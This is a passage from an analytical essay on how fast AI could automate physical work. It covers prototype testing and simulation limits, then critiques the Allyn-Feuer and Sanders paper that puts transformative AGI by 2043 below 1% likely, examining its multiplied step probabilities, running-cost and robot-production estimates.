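Making AI faster at design soon stops shortening engineering projects, because testing prototypes and certifying the product take up most of the time. A more capable model can still shorten a project a lot if its designs need fewer prototypes.

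AI can also help with physical work. In Anthropic's 2025 Project Fetch, eight employees with no robotics background programmed a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The four who could use Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other four completed six. On tasks that both teams finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Much of its advantage came from working out how to connect to the robot and read its sensors. Two teams of four are a very small sample, and people still had to handle the robot. With today's robots, a fully automatic test laboratory is likely only for repetitive jobs, such as loading samples into a machine.

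Slow tests are not by themselves a reason to expect late automation, because human engineers have to wait for them too. If an AI does everything that an engineer does and then waits twelve weeks for a durability test, the engineer's job has been automated, even though the product arrives no sooner. Slow tests mainly limit how fast products improve. They could delay the automation itself if AI can learn good engineering judgement only from the results of many physical tests, which would be a practical example of Cotra's long training horizon.

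### Whether simulation can replace the tests

The usual reply is that engineers can do most of their trials on a computer. For the stent, this saves a great deal of time and money. A two-hour simulation costs about ten cents, at about five cents for an hour of processor time and not counting the software licence. A heart that beats 70 times a minute beats about 370 million times in ten years. In a physical durability test, a machine that flexes a permanent stent 50 times a second needs 85 days to reproduce that, about a thousand times as long as one of Astra's simulations.

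The two don't give the same information, though, because the two-hour simulation covers only a single expansion of the stent, with no heartbeat, blood vessel or corrosion. It also leaves out crimping, the step in which a machine squeezes the stent onto the balloon. To see how much this matters, the researchers ran one of Astra's earlier designs through a fuller model that includes crimping and damage to the metal. The design had shown 25% less strain than the original in the simple simulation, but only 14% less in the fuller one. Part of the difference may come from the two models using different magnesium alloys.

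In the fuller model, the new design's most damaged spot had 63% less damage than the original's. But the model also revealed problems that Astra couldn't have detected and that an engineer would want to know about before making the stent. The new design took about 16% more force to crimp, neighbouring bends touched when the machine squeezed it fully, and slightly more of the metal overall reached the point where tiny holes start to join up.

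More accurate simulations take more computing. Running all 15 simulations in the fuller model, one after another, would have taken between 11 and 24 days instead of about 30 hours. Halving the size of the simulated pieces in every direction, to capture more detail, gives eight times as many pieces. In a simulation of a fast event, such as a car crash, it usually also doubles the number of time steps, so the computation grows 16-fold. If compute per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, an engineer with a fixed budget waits about eight years for each halving. Companies can spend more, and AI models trained on earlier simulations can give quick approximate answers, but those answers are only reliable for designs similar to those in the training data.

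Simulations also need physical measurements. Engineers set the metal's properties in the simple stent model using one stretching test, and in the fuller model using tests that bent the metal back and forth. Simulation saves so many tests because these measurements can be reused for thousands of designs in the same alloy, though a new alloy requires new measurements.

Optimisation makes missing measurements more dangerous, because an optimiser may choose designs that the simulation gets wrong. In Tosca's run from the original stent, the strain at one spot reached about 2.7 times the highest measured strain. The simulation held stress constant beyond the measured range, so Tosca, which was set to reduce stress, had no signal that the strain there was increasing. A more capable AI might recognise the problem and request another material test, but someone would still have to do it.

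Engineers can save time by testing many designs at once. Testing twenty designs on twenty machines takes no longer than testing one, so a company can spend more money to wait less. This doesn't help when each test depends on the result of the last, or when the process being tested is itself slow, such as a magnesium stent dissolving in the body.

Even so, physical testing alone is a weak reason to expect a delay of decades. Forty years is enough time for 24 consecutive projects of 86 weeks each, without any help from AI. Testing would hold up a general-purpose robot for that long only if the robot needed dozens of hardware generations, each dependent on the last, or if each generation took far longer to develop than an ordinary machine. Long tests of wear and of safety around people could lengthen each generation, but a company can sell an early version and collect much of that evidence while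 customers use it.

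## Multiplying the probabilities of the necessary steps

Few of the obstacles examined so far would by themselves delay physical automation for forty years. A forecaster can still argue that automation requires so many steps that at least one will probably fail. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders make the fullest version of this argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, a semiconductor physicist by training, worked at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

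The contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The authors call this "transformative AGI" and take human cost to mean $25 an hour, including the robot body and a share of the training bill. This is generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less. But the contest's definition requires only that AI could be trained to do these tasks, while the authors also require that it be in large-scale use by 2043. In their hardware calculations, it does 10% of the world's work. A machine as intelligent as a person would fail both tests if it cost $1,000 an hour. Cheap, capable machines that factories had only begun to build by 2043 would meet the contest's definition but not the authors' stricter one.

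### Ten steps and their product

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Progress is fast, but nobody knows how to do it |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | Many skills take years of practice, with each attempt building on the last |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | Costs must fall about 100,000-fold |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% | Robots are improving, but their price and scale are uncertain |
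| Production of chips and power expands enough | 46% | Factories and power plants take years to build |
| Regulation doesn't cause too long a delay | 70% | Governments will probably react to lost jobs and security risks |
| AI doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | Advanced AI may itself advise people to slow down |
| Wars don't | 70% | A 40% chance of severe war, and 75% of such wars would delay AGI past the deadline |
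| Pandemics don't | 90% | About 5% each for natural and engineered ones |
| Depressions don't | 95% | A 10% chance of one, and half would cause too long a delay |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the authors multiply them:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%.

The five technical steps have a joint probability of about 1.1%, and multiplying that by the 38% chance of avoiding all five possible delays gives about 0.4%. No single estimate is extreme. Ten steps with a 58% chance each would give the same result, and the average step would need a 93% chance to bring the result to even odds. The next table shows how the result changes with more optimistic estimates. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

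| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Cost step raised to 90% | 2.2% |
| Learning step raised to 90% | 5% |
| Algorithm step raised to 90% | 8% |
| Robots, and chips and power, raised to 80% each | 18% |
| No risk of delay from regulation, AI, war, pandemic or depression | 47% |

A reader therefore has to disagree with the paper's estimates for most of the steps to get a high probability. This makes the forecast robust only if the ten steps are separate requirements.

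### Where the 16% comes from

The cost step lowers the result the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, close to Dettmers's figure and far above Carlsmith's. They argue that a real neuron is about a thousand times as complex as an artificial one, based largely on the same simulated-neuron study that best supports Dettmers's figure. They also assume that each neuron computes about 100 times a second, because it has to compute whether to fire even when it stays silent. At their estimate, running a brain-sized AI on H100s that each do 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s for $2.50 an hour would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

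However, they spread their probability evenly over ten outcomes for how much computation AI will need, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less to 10²⁵ or more, rather than assuming it will need as much as the brain. For the hardware of the late 2030s, they give a 50% chance that compute per dollar improves about tenfold, 40% for a hundredfold and 8% for more. Combining the two gives 50 possible outcomes, and those that cost less than $25 an hour have a total probability of 16%.

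These categories are very coarse. An AI that needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on hardware ten times better than in 2023 costs exactly $25 an hour, which the authors count as a failure. Counting outcomes at exactly $25 as successes would have raised the 16% to about 25%.

The cost step also overlaps with the algorithm step. When critics asked what the 60% meant, the authors explained that the algorithms have to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. But the cost step includes a 40% chance that AI needs more than ten brains' worth of computation, which is hardly realistic by their own estimate of the brain's computation. Excluding those outcomes would raise the 16% to 26%. Both changes together would raise it to about 42%, though the final result would still be about 1%.

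### When success in one step makes others likelier

The chance that two things both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

A step's chance of success once earlier steps have succeeded can be very different from its chance on its own. Suppose technology is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and each of five steps has a 90% chance if it advances quickly and a 20% chance if it advances slowly. Each step then has a 55% chance on its own, and multiplying the five chances together gives 5%. But the true chance that all five succeed is half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.2⁵, or about 30%. Once four steps have succeeded, technology is almost certainly advancing quickly, so the fifth has a chance of nearly 90%.

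The authors say they allowed for this. Their 46% chance for chips and power assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and would be much lower otherwise. They also think success in earlier steps makes some later ones less likely. A country has more reason to start a war if its rival is about to replace workers with cheap machines, and a government has more reason to regulate if voters fear for their jobs.

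Critics doubt that the authors fully accounted for the earlier steps having succeeded. The 70% chance that war doesn't derail progress rests mostly on the risk that China invades Taiwan, which made 92% of the most advanced chips in 2019. But this step assumes that the world has already expanded chip production enormously, and companies would probably have built many of the new factories outside Taiwan. The authors replied that this was a great criticism and that their odds may be based too closely on where factories are today.

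The critic who raised the point about Taiwan also noted that the list includes events that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up. If each of three such events, for example an unexpected economic boom, had a 5% chance of putting the world on track for AGI, the total probability would rise to over 14%. At 1% each, it would be about 3%. The critic conceded that a boom can't help much if the technology is decades away. Still, a forecast this low depends heavily on surprises missing from the list.

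### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, who also criticised Cotra's anchors, calls the general problem the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. People do this because they hesitate to call any stage nearly certain and because they overlook routes that skip a stage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves discuss the best-known example. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is much stronger than he first looked, so 50% was a poor estimate for the sixth.

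One failed forecast doesn't show that multiplying the probabilities of each step is a bad method. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the share who get through each stage, which works because they can measure those shares. Forecasters have to guess the probabilities for a sequence of inventions that has never happened.

The more serious objection is that strength in one step can sometimes make up for weakness in another. If five independent test scores are each equally likely to be above or below average, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their total is above average is 1 in 2. Automation may depend on something more like the total. A very capable AI might do good work with a mediocre robot body, and a very efficient algorithm would need fewer chips and power plants. Setting a separate threshold for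 each step rules out many combinations that would do the job.

They replied that existing robot bodies aren't good enough for most jobs, however intelligent the controller. If they were, companies would already be paying people in poor countries to steer robots remotely, but few do. This is a good argument. Few companies do this perhaps partly because steering through a camera without a sense of touch is slow, but a clever AI would have the same difficulty.

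The authors also test their method by applying it to 2100. They raise the probability for algorithms to 85%, cheap running costs to 75%, robots to 90%, and chips and power to 99%. They drop the requirement that AI learn faster than humans, because AI could learn at a human pace and still be ready by 2100. The product is 41%, which shows that the method can produce a large number and that the deadline accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates. Even so, 41% by 2100 is a very long timeline, since it means transformative AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2100 or never.

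### Whether early AI would help with the later steps

If AI of the early 2030s speeds up research on chips, robots and algorithms, several steps get easier at once. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" predicts only modest help. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, and computers have helped design better computers for decades, but neither set off an explosion of growth. The paper notes that millions of intelligent people don't work on AI or chips because nobody pays them to, and argues that an AI that costs as much as a person wouldn't change that. It also argues that the first AI to match people would arrive so late that little time would remain to build anything before 2043.

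Critics answer that an AI worker at a human wage would still be a bargain, because it could work day and night and its owner could copy it, switch it to another field or dismiss it at once. They add that AI could do computer-based research much faster than a person. The authors accept that AI will be very valuable long before it meets their definition, and they think the main disagreement is over how quickly AI will improve itself.

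AI can plausibly make algorithms more efficient and design better chips within a few years, but it can do much less to speed up the construction of a power plant. Helping with physical construction would require the robots whose arrival is in question. The multiplication is therefore most open to challenge at the algorithm, learning and cost steps, whose probabilities multiply to 0.04.

### The price of running AI since 2023

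Recent prices provide a partial test of the cost step. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices for running models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of achieving a given score on these tests fell about five- to tenfold a year. Competition and cheaper hardware caused part of this fall. To isolate the contribution of better algorithms, they looked only at openly available models and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the algorithmic contribution at 3.22-fold a year on one set of hard science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

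At this rate, the cost of a human-level AI would fall 100,000-fold from its 2023 level in five to seven years. Even with the lowest algorithmic figure, 1.54-fold a year, and the 27% a year that the authors observed for hardware, it would take about 17 years and finish before 2043. The authors projected a trend for hardware but only spread their uncertainty evenly for software, and the lack of a software trend now looks like a serious omission.

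The strongest reply is that nobody can apply these rates to a machine that doesn't exist yet. Prices fall after somebody reaches a level of performance, but each new level is more expensive to reach. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on the tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Suppose an AI able to do nearly all work first appears in 2040 and costs $250,000 an hour. Even if its price falls five- to tenfold a year, it won't reach $25 an hour until sometime from 2044 to 2046.

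Prices per token are a poor guide here, because an employer pays for finished work. If someone checks every attempt and the AI tries again until it succeeds, then on average

cost per completed task = (price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of checking) / chance of success.

Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Ignoring checking, each success costs 40 cents. A newer model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 500,000 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, so each success costs $1.11. The cost per success has nearly tripled even though the price per token has fallen fivefold. But when work takes skill to check, reliability matters more than the price of tokens. If a person spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the older model costs $10.40 per success and the newer one $6.67.

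Two examples described earlier show how much the cost depends on the task. The Bun rewrite used about $165,000 of computing and replaced an estimated 6,000 hours of engineering. That comes to about $27.50 per hour of human work, just above the paper's $25 limit and much less than such engineers earn. GPT-6 Astra's runs on the ARC games cost 23 to 69 times what human testers received per game. The Bun figure relies on an estimate by an interested party and leaves out his own time, and the ARC games are puzzles, not work that anyone needs done. Still, a cost of around $25 per hour no longer seems remote for some skilled computer work.

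Computing costs are low for the physical work that robots can already do. A model such as π0 runs on a single desktop card or on the robot's own computer, so it costs far less to run than an H100 at $2.50 an hour. This is weak evidence that a robot plumber would be cheap to run, because π0 can't do a plumber's job and a model that could might be thousands of times larger. A thousandfold increase in computing alone would bring the cost close to or above $25 an hour, depending on the card. The probability of the cost step now looks well above 16%, and perhaps above 50%, but 90% would be hard to justify for physical work.

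### How many robots, and how soon

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split their $25 an hour into $15 for computing and $10 for the robot body. They assume that a robot lasts 20,000 working hours, longer than a long-haul truck (about 12,000) but shorter than a computer-controlled milling machine (30,000). At $10 an hour, the robot can cost up to $200,000.

Current purchase prices meet this condition only if the robot works fast enough. Figure's humanoid, at an estimated $130,000, would cost $6.50 an hour over 20,000 hours of use. But Figure's robot sorted packages at about a quarter of a worker's speed, so the body alone would cost $26 for each hour of human work replaced, which is too much to meet the condition. Repairs and human helpers would add to the cost, as would a shorter working life.

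The estimate of how many robots are needed starts from 10% of the world's workers, or about a trillion hours of work a year. If 80% of those hours require a physical body, robots have to work 800 billion hours a year. If each robot lasts 20,000 working hours, replacing worn-out robots takes 40 million new ones a year, a little under half the world's annual production of motor vehicles. If each robot works half of all hours, it lasts about four and a half years, and the whole fleet is around 180 million.

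The paper cites Tesla, which took 13 years to go from a few hundred cars a year to a million, as a sign of how slow such growth is. Tesla's production grew roughly 1.7- to 2-fold a year over that period. The table shows when robot production would reach 40 million at various growth rates, assuming that makers build 20,000 sufficiently capable robots in the first year.

| Growth a year | First year is 2026 | First year is 2033 |
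|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2045 | 2052 |
| 1.7-fold | 2041 | 2048 |
| Doubling | 2037 | 2044 |
| Tripling | 2033 | 2040 |

The first column is too optimistic, because no company can yet build a robot that does most manual jobs. If the first such robot appears in 2033, production has to grow faster than Tesla's did to reach the target by 2043. It might grow that fast, since car makers and electronics firms could convert existing factories, and demand for a machine that did most manual work at $25 an hour would be enormous. But sustaining the fastest growth rate for years would also require more motors, gears, sensors and batteries than suppliers make now. The 60% estimate for robots is therefore reasonable, and could even be generous given how seldom robots succeed at unfamiliar tasks.

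The step also shows how a deadline can exaggerate pessimism. If production reached 40 million robots in 2047, the forecast for 2043 would count as a complete failure, even though physical automation would have arrived only four years late.

### The steps that nobody can check yet

The learning step looks more promising than it did in 2023, mostly because of how developers now train robots. The paper compares a robot to an apprentice chef, who can't learn from a hundred soufflés baked one at a time faster than they can be baked. It suggests three ways round this: realistic simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, and many robots that learn together. The paper treats it as uncertain whether people would agree to wear sensors, but Generalist AI has since gathered enough such recordings to teach robots short tasks. Nobody has used them to teach a robot a trade, so an estimate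 of 90% for this step is still a guess.

The evidence for the algorithm step has only partly held up. In 2023 the authors listed planning, reflection and learning over time as things GPT-style models couldn't do. Later models plan and reflect, but they still lack lasting learning. The authors also cited AI's years of failure at supposedly easy jobs, including driving. Waymo's taxis weaken that example, though they took far longer than the industry had promised.

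Chip and power production has grown fast enough so far, but the paper's larger scenarios require amounts that no one has tried to produce. Its range for training alone runs from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) to a billion. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much compute the AI will need, and a few more years of factory construction won't resolve that.

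The five possible delays can't be tested until much closer to 2043. If the risks were spread evenly over the period, about a sixth of them would have passed since 2023, raising the combined chance of avoiding a long delay from 38% to about 45%. The authors expect the danger to grow as AGI approaches, so even that increase may be too large. But these steps concern governments, wars and pandemics, so they don't support a forecast that missing algorithms or compute will delay the robots until the 2060s. Someone who thinks the robots will be ready by 2035 could accept all five.
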